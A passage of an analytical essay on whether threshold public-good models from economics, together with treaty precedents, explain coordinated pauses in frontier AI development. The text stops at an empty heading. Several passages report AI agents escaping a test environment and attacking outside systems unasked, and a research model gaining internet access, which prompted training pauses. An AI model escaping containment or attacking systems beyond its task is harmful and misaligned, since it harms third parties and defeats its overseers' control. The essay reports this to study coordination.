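# Do provision-point models fit continuing restraint from dangerous AI development?

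## What a provision point is, and what restraint from AI development asks

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to pay for it. National defence is the usual example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* adds infrastructure, education and environmental protection. People who did not pay cannot easily be excluded from the benefit, so each member has a reason to leave the paying to others, which economists call free riding. When many people free ride, the group ends up with too little of the good or none.

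Provision-point models describe lumpy public goods, which can't be provided in part. A bridge is lumpy because a town that raises only half the money for it gets no usable bridge. Street cleaning isn't, since a town with half the money it wanted can still clean its streets less often. The provision point, or threshold, is the number or total of contributions below which the group gets nothing. It is usually written *k*, with *n* for the number of people in the group.

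In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that work on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, ought to slow down. More than a thousand of the industry's employees wrote that competition keeps any one company from slowing alone. This seems like a provision-point problem, because slower development might benefit everyone, including a company that kept racing, but might do little good until enough companies took part. The comparison is attractive because economists have proved some encouraging results about provision points. It is also suspect, because a developer that holds back this month can start again next month, whereas a town that contributes to a bridge builds it only once.

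### Five players and a threshold of three

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, studied the simplest version of the game. Each person contributes either a fixed amount or nothing. Everyone gets the good if enough people contribute. Otherwise nobody does, and the contributors either lose what they gave or have it refunded, depending on the variant. They looked for the game's Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices, one for each person, where nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

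Cartwright, Stepanova and Xue (2019), in *Impulse balance and framing effects in threshold public good games*, work through an example with numbers from a 1998 experiment on whether the wording of such a game changes what people do. There are five players, and each holds 60. The good appears if at least three of them give up their 60, and it is then worth 185 to each of the five. They choose at the same time, and there is no refund. What a player ends up with depends on how many of the other four contribute:

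| Others who contribute | Player contributes | Player keeps the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 185 | 60 |
| 3 or 4 | 185 | 245 |

It is an equilibrium, though a poor one, for nobody to contribute. Each player then has 60, and a lone contributor would give that up and get nothing in return, so no player has a reason to contribute alone.

Now suppose exactly three contribute. Those three end up with 185 each, and the two who kept their money have 245 each. If one of the two also contributed, that player would drop to 185, having paid for a good that already exists. If one of the three withdrew, the good would not be provided, and that player would have only the 60 they kept instead of 185. So again nobody wants to change their choice. There are ten equilibria of this kind, one for every possible set of three contributors, and in each the group has 1,045 in total, compared with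 300 when nobody gives.

No other number of contributors is stable. With one or two, each contributor would be better off not paying. With four, any one of them could stop contributing, still enjoy the good and be 60 better off.

A contributor is *pivotal* if their withdrawal alone would cause the group to lose the good. Nobody is pivotal when four people contribute, but when exactly three do, all of them are, and this keeps them contributing without a contract or outside enforcement.

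### Assurance and temptation

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, distinguished two motives that people tend to lump together as free riding. In the paper's example, a plain is flooding, and only a dike six feet high will hold back the river. A villager who helps while the others stay at home loses 100 in wasted effort. If the others build the dike, a villager who helps gains 900 and one who stays at home gains 950. The villager stays at home either way, but for different reasons. If the others are idle, there is nobody to free ride on, and the villager stays at home because he lacks assurance that his work won't be wasted. He is tempted to free ride only when the others are working.

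The mayor in Tabarrok's story can remove the risk of losing the 100 and the temptation to stay at home separately. The mayor could first announce that work will begin only if enough people turn up to finish the dike. This is an assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others pledge too and is otherwise void or refunded. Nobody can now lose the 100, but a villager can still stay at home and collect 950. The mayor could then require everyone in town to agree before work begins. This is a unanimity requirement, the case in which *k* = *n*. A villager who stays at home now gets no dike and so loses the 950. Everyone helping becomes a Nash equilibrium even among entirely selfish people, because each of them is pivotal.

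The five-player game falls between the mayor's two schemes. Once three players are contributing, none of them is tempted to leave, because each would lose 125 by doing so. Reaching three is harder. A contribution makes a difference only if exactly two of the other four players contribute, so without a refund it pays only when a player thinks the chance of that is above 60/185, or about 32%. If the others each contribute independently with the same probability, contributing pays only when that probability is between roughly 37% and 63%. Below that range the player expects too few others to contribute and the money to be wasted, while above it the player expects the others to reach three on their own.

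If the 60 is refunded whenever the total falls short, contributing is worthwhile at any probability above zero and below about 67%. The refund therefore removes the fear of giving in vain but leaves the temptation to let others contribute almost unchanged. This fits Palfrey and Rosenthal's general proof that, when players choose at random, every equilibrium without a refund has a corresponding equilibrium with a refund and more expected contributors.

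Near the threshold, then, a provision-point problem can fairly be described as one of assurance more than temptation. Tabarrok likewise notes that the public good problem disappears only at the pivot point. An assurance contract does not guarantee success either. If two people each expect the other not to sign, neither gains by signing, and the contract can fail as both expected. Tabarrok's remedy is the dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser pays those who signed if the scheme fails. When everyone's signature is required, this makes signing the better choice whatever one expects the others to do.

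*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) gives the most hopeful result in this literature. People choose how much to give towards a streetlight, and a collector returns the money if the total falls short of the price. Suppose the light costs 1 and two neighbours value it at 0.6 each. Giving nothing is an equilibrium, since neither would pay the whole price alone, but it is fragile. Nobody sensible offers more than 0.6, so each neighbour knows that an offer below 0.4 can never get the light built, while a larger one might. Once people rule out these pointless offers and offers above their own valuation, the only equilibria left are those in which the light is built and the contributions add up to exactly the price.

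This is a strong result for a simple refund rule, but it requires everyone to know what the light is worth to everyone else, which Bagnoli and Lipman themselves call a very strong assumption. It also requires people to be able to adjust the size of their gift. In the five-player game they cannot, and the outcome in which nobody contributes is harder to rule out.

### What developers would abstain from

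Restraint means abstaining, period after period, from developing AI beyond an agreed limit or pace. Returning to the restrained work is called a resumption, and a secret resumption is also called a breakout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases in which people contribute resources from cases in which they hold back from doing something harmful, such as polluting. Restraint is the second kind. A developer contributes by forgoing progress, which gives everyone time to understand the systems, secure them and set up oversight. If that time is used well, the chance of catastrophe falls.

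In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. The signatories warned that once AI systems automate AI research, capabilities may run ahead of anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing the frontier. Signing did not commit anyone to stop anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. That is a sensible aim if the obstacle is a lack of assurance that others will slow down too.

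Axios (2026), in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, instead describes a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. A pure assurance problem also includes the risk of acting alone, as with the villager who fears working on a dike that nobody else will finish. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a lab also does better by racing when all the others have slowed. Many people in the industry probably believe that too, but it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

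In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would get the same access as employees at each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recorded the replies from other company heads, which all came within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the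 direction correct but said the details needed work.

Nobody can count contributions until the parties agree on what a contribution is, and the proposals made in 2026 differ on this.

Amodei wants AI development to go more slowly, but he wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that it can be built safely, and he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The essay outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit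 would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a markedly more capable new model to improve later ones.

Anthropic adopted 14 days, as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the gap between 14 days and 60 to the pressure on labs to satisfy investors and keep up in the race. The company also delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling such a delay "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

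Others want a halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if those talks failed and China seemed set on racing regardless. Lifland's group also tried to estimate how long Anthropic's measures would delay the full automation of AI research. In its model, a 60-to-90-day waiting period delays it by a median of about two months, and a 14-day period, kept up throughout, by about two weeks. The six-week delay to pretraining adds only two or three days, because other research continues during that time. These are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the last figure is a little too low. Even so, a sacrifice that looks large to the company making it may add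 very little to the common good. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and judged that Amodei was offering to slow to 85 when the driver ought to stop.

The remaining form of restraint is a ban above a limit, where developers continue below the limit and nobody crosses it. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a forced pause and for making the most advanced AI illegal. Lifland favours caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei would let the government block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thinks the most feasible agreement between countries would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses,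 such as making biological weapons, and that a shared speed limit on self-improvement would be much harder to reach.

The form of restraint affects how well the model fits. A halt is close to the five-player game, because a developer has either stopped or not. A slower pace comes in degrees, and Bagnoli and Lipman showed that a simple collection can fail when the good comes in degrees. Suppose two neighbours could buy one streetlight for 1 or two for 2.3, and each values the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7. Both lights are worth having. But if the neighbours have put in 2.3 between them, at least one has given more than 1, and that neighbour can take back 1, lose only the second light and come out 0.3 ahead. Two lights are therefore never a stable outcome of a simple collection. Similarly, a lab is again tempted to trim its waiting period from 60 days to 14 if the others' waiting still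 provides most of the delay, because it would keep most of the benefit.

Some people think restraint is not worth having. The investor David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argues that slowing down lets adversaries without such scruples catch up, and he suspected that the September calls were an attempt to capture the regulators. Delay also means forgoing benefits. Amodei does not dispute this, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If these drawbacks outweigh the reduction in risk, there is no public good to provide, and no reason to ask how many contributors it needs.

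### The four premises

The provision-point model is appealing to anyone who thinks restraint is worth having, because it implies that once enough developers reach the threshold together, self-interest will keep them there. A conditional pledge, in which a developer promises to abstain if specified others abstain or for as long as they do, would then serve the same purpose as the mayor's announcement. This reasoning depends on four premises.

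1. The contribution is made once. A player hands over the 60, and the matter is closed. A developer that observes a waiting period for one model faces the same choice again with the next.

2. The threshold is known and fixed. All five players know before they choose that three contributions are enough. None of the proposals of 2026 comes with an agreed number of developers whose restraint would suffice.

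3. A contributor at the threshold loses by withdrawing. In the example the loss is 125, and it comes at once and with certainty. For a developer the corresponding sum is the harm it would suffer from a renewed race, less whatever it would gain by being ahead in one.

4. Everyone can see who has contributed. The mayor counts heads at the town hall, and the collector counts the money. AI companies train their models behind closed doors, which is why Amodei's plan begins with evaluators inside the building.

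## Paying once for a good and abstaining without end

The five-player game has only one round, so nobody can take back the 60 later, and nobody has to pay it again. The one-shot model therefore includes no assumption about whether contributions last.

People introduce the assumption of permanence when they apply the model to something like a bridge. A town can't easily recover the money spent on a bridge, which stands for decades, and the people who paid for it owe little more than some upkeep. Ignoring later dates does little harm in that case because little happens then that could change anyone's decision, whereas most decisions about restraint are made on those later dates.

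### Withdrawing, lasting and paying again

With a bridge, it is easy to confuse whether contributors can withdraw what they gave, whether the good lasts once the group has it, and whether the cost stops. Other goods show that these are separate questions. Contributors to a fireworks display can't get their money back, yet the display lasts only one evening. *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016) mentions the Louvre's art collection, which took centuries to assemble, but which France could still sell to private collectors, sharing the proceeds among its citizens.

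| Good | Can contributors withdraw? | Does it last without further contributions? | Does the cost stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | No | Yes, with some upkeep | Nearly |
| Fireworks display | No | No | Yes |
| Museum collection | Yes | Yes | Nearly |
| Dike that needs repair every year | No | No | No |
| Restraint from AI development | Partly | No | No |

A developer can't take back a month it has already spent waiting, but it can undo what the wait achieved, which was to keep existing systems further from systems that nobody yet knows how to control. A developer that resumes can close that gap, including the part that other developers' restraint created, and can close it faster if it kept buying chips while it waited. Leaving a restraint agreement can therefore do more damage than cancelling a subscription.

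Now suppose the five players are developers who play the same game every month. Abstaining costs each of them 60 that month, and all five get a benefit of 185 that month if at least three abstain. In a month with exactly three abstainers, each of them still loses 125 by leaving, so three developers could keep abstaining forever without any of them wanting to change. Anyone who argues that restraint must fail because it never ends therefore needs to give another reason.

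The price of a bridge is known in advance, but the gain a developer gives up each month by holding back may grow as chips and methods improve. If that gain starts at 60 and rises by an illustrative 10% a month, it is about 171 in the twelfth month and 188 in the thirteenth. In the thirteenth month, even a pivotal developer does better by leaving, although it then loses the whole benefit of 185. The benefit may rise too, if the systems within reach become more dangerous, and then the comparison could go either way.

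Past restraint also doesn't secure later benefits. If three developers abstain for eleven months and one of them resumes in the twelfth, the other two get nothing for that month's 60. With the bridge, a townsman who regrets paying can't withdraw his share and deprive the others of it.

### What a refund could return

An organiser can refund the 60, but a developer that waited a month while too few others did can't get that time back, and it may also have fallen behind its rivals. A government could compensate the developer, but a rival that didn't wait would still have its head start.

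The nearest substitute for a refund is the right to resume, which lets a developer that finds itself abstaining almost alone go back to work and avoid further losses. This gives much of the protection of a refund if the developer finds out early, but little if it finds out late. Suppose the 60 is what a developer loses over a six-month pause, at 10 a month, and the other numbers stay as they were. With no right to resume, joining is worthwhile, as before, only when each of the others joins with a probability between roughly 37% and 63%. If the developer learns after one month that too few have joined, and resumes at once, it has lost 10, and joining is worthwhile from about 13% up to about 67%. If it learns only after four months, joining isn't worthwhile below about 29%.

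An organiser pays refunds only when the group falls short, but a developer with an unrestricted right to resume development can do so even after the group has succeeded, simply to get ahead. A conditional pledge is one way to limit this.

### When players can take contributions out again

Economists have studied withdrawal separately from the other two properties. Battaglini and colleagues let *n* players build up a common stock, *g*, over many periods. Each period, every player receives the same income and divides it between private spending and the stock. The stock doesn't wear out. It gives every player a benefit of α√*g* each period, so each addition is worth less than the last, and players discount a benefit one period away by a factor δ. In the reversible version, a player can also take out up to an equal share of the stock, *g*/*n*, and spend it. In the irreversible version, nobody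 can take anything out. The paper's examples of this version include a bridge and a road.

The theory looks first at players who respond only to the current size of the stock, whoever built it up or ran it down. Economists call a stable pattern of such behaviour a Markov equilibrium. The stock settles where one more unit is worth exactly the unit it costs:

- With irreversible contributions the unit stays in the stock, and the player enjoys it in every later period, so α/(2√*g*(1 − δ)) = 1.
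- With reversible contributions the player enjoys the extra unit for one period. Everyone then contributes less or takes some out until the stock is back at its usual level, and only 1/*n* of the unit comes back to the player who added it. So α/(2√*g*) + δ/*n* = 1.
- A planner who counted the benefit to all *n* players would choose the stock at which *n*α/(2√*g*(1 − δ)) = 1.

For three players, with the experiment's values (α = 4 and δ = 0.75), the stock settles at 64 if contributions are irreversible and at about 7 if they are reversible. Free riding keeps both far below the best outcome, which is the planner's choice of 576. The reversible stock is lower because each player expects the others to withdraw and spend what he adds.

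However, withdrawal can be useful because players who remember what happened can threaten to run the stock down if anyone stops contributing. Battaglini and colleagues prove that this threat can sustain the planner's outcome when contributions are reversible, if players care enough about the future. When contributions are irreversible, no threat can achieve that outcome, since the worst players can do is stop adding. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether being able to withdraw helps or harms, because that depends on whether people actually use such threats and believe them.

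The experiment tested this with 129 students at the California Institute of Technology and Columbia University. They played in groups of three or five, and each session used either the reversible or the irreversible rule throughout. After every period a die roll ended the match with a probability of 25%, which gave the players a reason to discount the future, and everyone played ten matches. The stocks after about ten periods were as follows:

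| Group | Markov prediction | Median observed | Best attainable by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, reversible | 7 | 16 | 576 |
| Five players, reversible | 6 | 26 | 800 |
| Three players, irreversible | 44 | 306 | 576 |
| Five players, irreversible | 42 | 350 | 800 |

The theory predicted that each player would contribute less than 4 units in the first period, but the medians in all the groups were between 10 and 15. Where players could not withdraw, these contributions stayed in the stock and later ones added to them. Players in the reversible groups took their early contributions out again, and withdrawals made up 28% of all decisions in groups of three and 36% in groups of five. These groups did not improve with practice, as their stocks were no higher in the last five matches than in the first five.

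Threats did little to help the reversible groups, whose stock ended close to the Markov prediction. Players gave more after a period in which the group had given more, and less after one in which contributions had been uneven, but they could punish a shirker only by giving less to everybody.

This is good evidence that a right to withdraw can undo a promising start, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. It doesn't estimate how restraint would fare, because the good in the experiment came in degrees with no threshold, the players could turn the stock directly into private gain, and no match lasted longer than 17 periods. Developers could also punish a particular company, for example by refusing to share research with one that had resumed.

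Upkeep alone seems to be less of a problem than withdrawal. *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* (2014), the theory paper behind the experiment, allows the stock to wear out, so that players must keep topping it up. The best stable outcome still approaches the efficient one as players become more patient, provided they can't withdraw their contributions. If they can, a range of inefficient outcomes remains stable, however patient they are.

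### An entry threshold that states passed and one they never reached

Treaties offer a longer record than laboratory experiments do, and many have a legal provision point, the minimum number of ratifications needed for the treaty to take effect. The 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines required 40. In the first two days, 122 countries signed it, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), and it entered into force in 1999.

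Even after the Mine Ban Treaty reached its threshold, a state could leave on six months' notice unless it was at war. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, as the mine-clearance charity MAG recorded, and Finland and Poland followed on 10 January and 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, called this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The departing states gave Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Ukraine, which is at war, says it has "suspended" the treaty, but Canada, the United Nations and legal experts hold that the treaty does not allow suspension, as Global Rift reports.

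These states left after years of compliance because the burden of continuing had grown. The threshold of 40 applied only to the treaty's entry into force and doesn't keep members from leaving afterward. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't lapse merely because its membership falls below the number that brought it into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

Most members have stayed in the landmine ban through a quarter of a century of other wars, so the case is not entirely bleak. Such a ban may also withstand defections better than AI restraint would, because each country that keeps it spares its own farmers and children, whatever its neighbours do. The good was also never complete. Russia, China and the United States did not join, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 people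 killed or injured in 2025, the highest number since 2020.

Most states have refrained from nuclear testing even though the treaty banning it has never entered into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by all 44 states it names. The United States and China signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign. On a simple provision-point reading, the contributors have fallen short of the threshold and ought to have taken their contributions back, which here means giving up their restraint. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but the United States, which had carried out more than a thousand tests, stopped in 1992 and did not resume for decades. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but said it would still not test unless the United States did.

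So states can pass an entry threshold and later resume what they had given up, and they can also abstain for decades without reaching one. But the nuclear case may make restraint look easier than it would be for AI. The older nuclear powers had already learned most of what they needed from explosions and could maintain their weapons with computer models and laboratory work, so they lost little by going another year without tests. An AI developer that pauses gives up the next model and whatever it would have learned from building it. The two treaties suggest that what states give up by abstaining for another year matters more than whether the number of signatures once reached a target.

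### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The following month, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (the trial-and-reward stage of training) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring, and that its largest planned training run stayed on hold.

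OpenAI paused training a second time after a research model gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October (dates from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

OpenAI paused without waiting for a threshold number of rivals to do the same. When OpenAI announced the August pause, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The condition for ending the September pause also concerned OpenAI alone, regardless of how many rivals were abstaining or racing. The company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards",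 as quoted in Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

This is a weak test of whether companies will contribute to a public good. OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since a further escape would have harmed its customers and its reputation, and eleven days is much shorter than the months or years that supporters of a halt have in mind. It does illustrate that the decision to pause recurs. OpenAI faced it twice within about six weeks, and the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reported that the company did not rule out further temporary pauses. Part of the cost also outlasted the first pause, because OpenAI pays for its new monitoring for as long as it runs it. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

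### Restraint with a finish line

A supporter of a pause can reply that restraint is only a means of getting work done during the pause: developing better methods for controlling models, making data centres more secure, and setting up working rules and inspectors. This work accumulates, and a developer that resumes can't undo it; a published method, for example, stays published. If the group needs six months of such work, then six months of restraint is like the money needed to build a bridge, and once developers have contributed it they can stop holding back.

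The arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose the six-month pause costs each developer 10 a month, and the 185 arrives only at the end and only if three developers have abstained throughout. At the start, each of the three faces a cost of 60 for a good worth 185. After five months, each faces a remaining cost of only 10 for the same good. The incentive to keep abstaining therefore grows as the end approaches, whereas it shrank in the monthly game with a rising cost. But the developers have to believe that all three will last. If they expect one to drop out in the fifth month, they gain nothing by abstaining for the first four, and none of them should begin.

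The end date also has to stay fixed. Suppose the developers complete their six months and learn that the work needs six more. They can't recover the 60 they have already given up, and giving up another 60 for a good worth 185 still looks worthwhile, so they continue. If this happens three times, they will have given up 240 for a good worth 185, although each decision to continue was reasonable when they made it. Some developers might foresee this and refuse to start, while others might declare the work finished too early.

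OpenAI's experience gives some reason to expect the threshold to move. The August pause had a definite purpose, and within weeks the next escape showed that the company had not achieved it. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access for frontier training. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said three weeks later that they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. That doesn't prove the pause was useless, because the new barriers are still in place and are the sort of lasting product the reply describes. But the company could not tell from the inside when the job was complete.

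A deeper difficulty arises if each generation of models brings new dangers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also concedes that such a case is hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. If that is right, the work done in one pause is durable but covers only the models that researchers understood at the time. The finish-line argument would then make restraint fit the provision-point model only one generation at a time, and developers would have to gather enough contributors for each generation.

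Some measures come closer to a single payment. A developer could destroy its chips or delete a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Destroying chips costs a great deal at once, and a developer that changes its mind has to replace them before it can resume. A government could go further and dismantle whole data centres, which would make the contribution hard to withdraw for as long as rebuilding takes. Deleting weights is less final, since the developer can train the model again if it still has the data, methods and machines.

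Poland's withdrawal from the landmine convention shows the limit of this. Poland joined in 2012 and had dismantled its entire stockpile by 2016, according to the military news site Sandboxx, but it left ten years later. Destroying the mines meant Poland could not restore its old position overnight, but it could still choose to do so. The same would be true of destroying chips, especially if factories elsewhere kept making them. A country that dismantles a data centre still has to refrain, every year afterwards, from building another.

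## How many developers must abstain, and whether that number stays fixed

In the five-player game, contributions from any three players are enough, and that number stays fixed throughout the game. The number of developers who must abstain depends on how their separate decisions combine and on which developers abstain, and it can change while they are abstaining.

### How contributions add up

Economists classify public goods by how individual contributions combine. If *q* is what each member contributes, the main types are:

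| Type | How much of the good the group gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | All the *q*s added together | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| Threshold | Nothing until the total reaches *k*, then all of it | A bridge |
| Weakest link | The smallest *q* | A sea wall in which each household builds its own stretch |
| Best shot | The largest *q* | Deflecting an asteroid |

When members can only contribute or not, a weakest-link good is a threshold good that needs all members to contribute (*k* = *n*), and a best-shot good is one that needs only one (*k* = 1). Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, studied a softer version of the weakest-link good, the "weaker-link" good, where the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones still help.

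*Why cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007), the economist Scott Barrett's book on global public goods, covers these types in separate chapters and gives another to mutual restraint, or "agreeing what states ought not to do". Restraint from AI development belongs there, but that category doesn't settle how many must abstain. If one country resumes nuclear testing, the others' restraint still reduces the total number of tests, whereas if one laboratory releases an engineered virus, it hardly matters that the others held back.

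AI could resemble either case, depending on the source of the danger. Suppose that each developer working beyond the agreed limit has its own 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. With five such developers, the yearly risk is 9.6%. Each one that abstains lowers it by about two percentage points, so there is no threshold and even a lone abstainer does some good. But if the danger comes from the first system that nobody can control, all five must abstain to prevent it, because any one of them could build it. If only four abstain, they achieve little beyond delay.

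Both dangers are probably real. Accidents like the escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face become more likely with each additional developer running such agents. Most of the 2026 proposals respond to the fear that AI will improve itself beyond human control. That danger is closer to a weakest-link problem, because one developer who doesn't abstain could be enough to cause it.

### Which developers, and for how long

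Delay may still be worth having, and its length depends on who abstains. Suppose developer A has just reached the agreed limit, and B, C, D and E are 2, 4, 9 and 18 months behind. Any developer that doesn't abstain continues at the same speed.

| Who abstains | Time until somebody crosses the limit |
|---|---|
| A | 2 months |
| A and B | 4 months |
| A, B and C | 9 months |
| A, B, C and D | 18 months |
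| B, C, D and E | None |
| All five | As long as all five hold |

"Any three of five" is the wrong kind of rule for restraint, because a developer's position matters as well as the number abstaining. If the leader's four rivals abstain but the leader does not, they achieve nothing, whereas the leader and one rival gain four months by abstaining.

The required number also rises with the length of the pause. If researchers need six months to make the next generation of models safe, the three leaders are enough. If they need two years, all five must abstain, and so must any newcomer that could catch up in that time. A few leaders can begin alone, but the length of their lead limits how long they can usefully continue that way. This fits the order of Amodei's plan, which starts with companies in democratic countries.

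A developer's lead may change while it pauses. Investors and engineers might move to competitors that are still working, which would shorten the lead. But followers that copy the leaders' published methods might slow down once they had less to copy. The leading American companies are so close together that a pause by one of them alone would gain little time either way.

### Counting resumptions

A threshold for contributors implies a second threshold for defectors. If the group needs *k* abstainers out of *n* developers, it still has the good when *n* − *k* of them resume development, but loses it when *n* − *k* + 1 do. With five developers, the group loses the good after three resumptions if *k* is 3, two if *k* is 4, and one if *k* is 5.

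With a bridge, people mostly care about reaching *k*, but with restraint they also have to stay there, and small chances of resumption add up. As an illustration rather than an estimate, suppose five developers are abstaining and each has a 1% chance per quarter of resuming for good, independently of the others. The chance that all five abstain through one quarter is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Over five years, each developer has twenty quarters in which it might resume, so the chance that all five last is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

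If the group can tolerate one resumption, the chance that restraint lasts five years rises from 37% to 77%. Each developer has a 0.99²⁰, or 82%, chance of abstaining for all five years. The chance that exactly four of the five do so is 5 × 0.82⁴ × 0.18, or about 41%, and the chance that all five do is 37%. Before rounding, these add up to 77%. If the group can tolerate two resumptions, the figure is 95%.

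A group that needs all five developers to abstain can reach similar odds only if each is much less likely to resume. For a 90% chance of lasting five years, each developer's chance of resuming would have to fall from 1% a quarter to about 0.1%.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. A new discovery, a war or a change of government could make several developers resume at once. Suppose the 1% is the chance per quarter of one event that makes all five resume together. Each developer is then exactly as reliable as before, but the group either loses everyone or nobody. Resumptions could also be contagious. Suppose each developer has its own independent 1% chance of being first, and the other four follow as soon as anyone resumes. The five-year chances of keeping the good are:

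| Resumptions the group can tolerate | Independent | One common cause | The first sets off the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 82% | 37% |
| One | 77% | 82% | 37% |
| Two | 95% | 82% | 37% |

A common cause helps a group that fails if any member resumes, because only one event each quarter could break it instead of five, but it harms a group that could have tolerated two resumptions. Contagion makes spare members useless, and the terms of a pledge can create contagion. If each developer promises to abstain only as long as *all* the others do, one resumption releases everybody, even when four abstainers would have been enough.

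### The most optimistic developer decides

These figures come from treating resumption as an accident, but developers could also resume because they had honestly concluded that it was safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered agents who all care about the common good, each of whom can take some initiative that affects everyone. The unilateralist's curse is that if each agent acts on its own judgement, they take the initiative more often than is best.

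A developer may wrongly conclude that resuming is safe or that it is dangerous, but only the first error leads it to resume. Suppose that resuming would in fact be harmful, and that each of five careful developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers it is 65%. The others can't stop a mistaken developer from resuming by abstaining themselves. When one resumption is enough to lose the good, the outcome depends on the most optimistic developer. If the group can tolerate one resumption, the outcome depends on the second most optimistic, and the chance of failure with five developers falls from 41% to 8%.

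The remedy in the paper's title is a principle of conformity, which discourages agents from acting alone on their own judgement. Developers could apply it by resuming only when most of the group thinks it is safe. In the example, the chance that three or more of the five make the same mistake is below 1%. Requiring all five to agree would be safer still, but if resuming is safe and each developer has a 10% chance of failing to recognise this, the rule would wrongly hold everyone back 41% of the time.

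A reasonable objection to conformity is that people who acted against prevailing opinion have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that even Bostrom and his co-authors concede that past experience doesn't clearly support conformity. But history is a poor guide to errors that would leave nobody to correct them, so anyone who thinks advanced AI could cause such an error has less reason to rely on that record.

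It is more doubtful that the errors are independent. Developers read the same research and hire from the same pool, so they may all be wrong together. This makes it less likely that at least one developer proceeds by mistake, but a majority vote also offers less protection than the 1% figure suggests.

### More developers and less computing power

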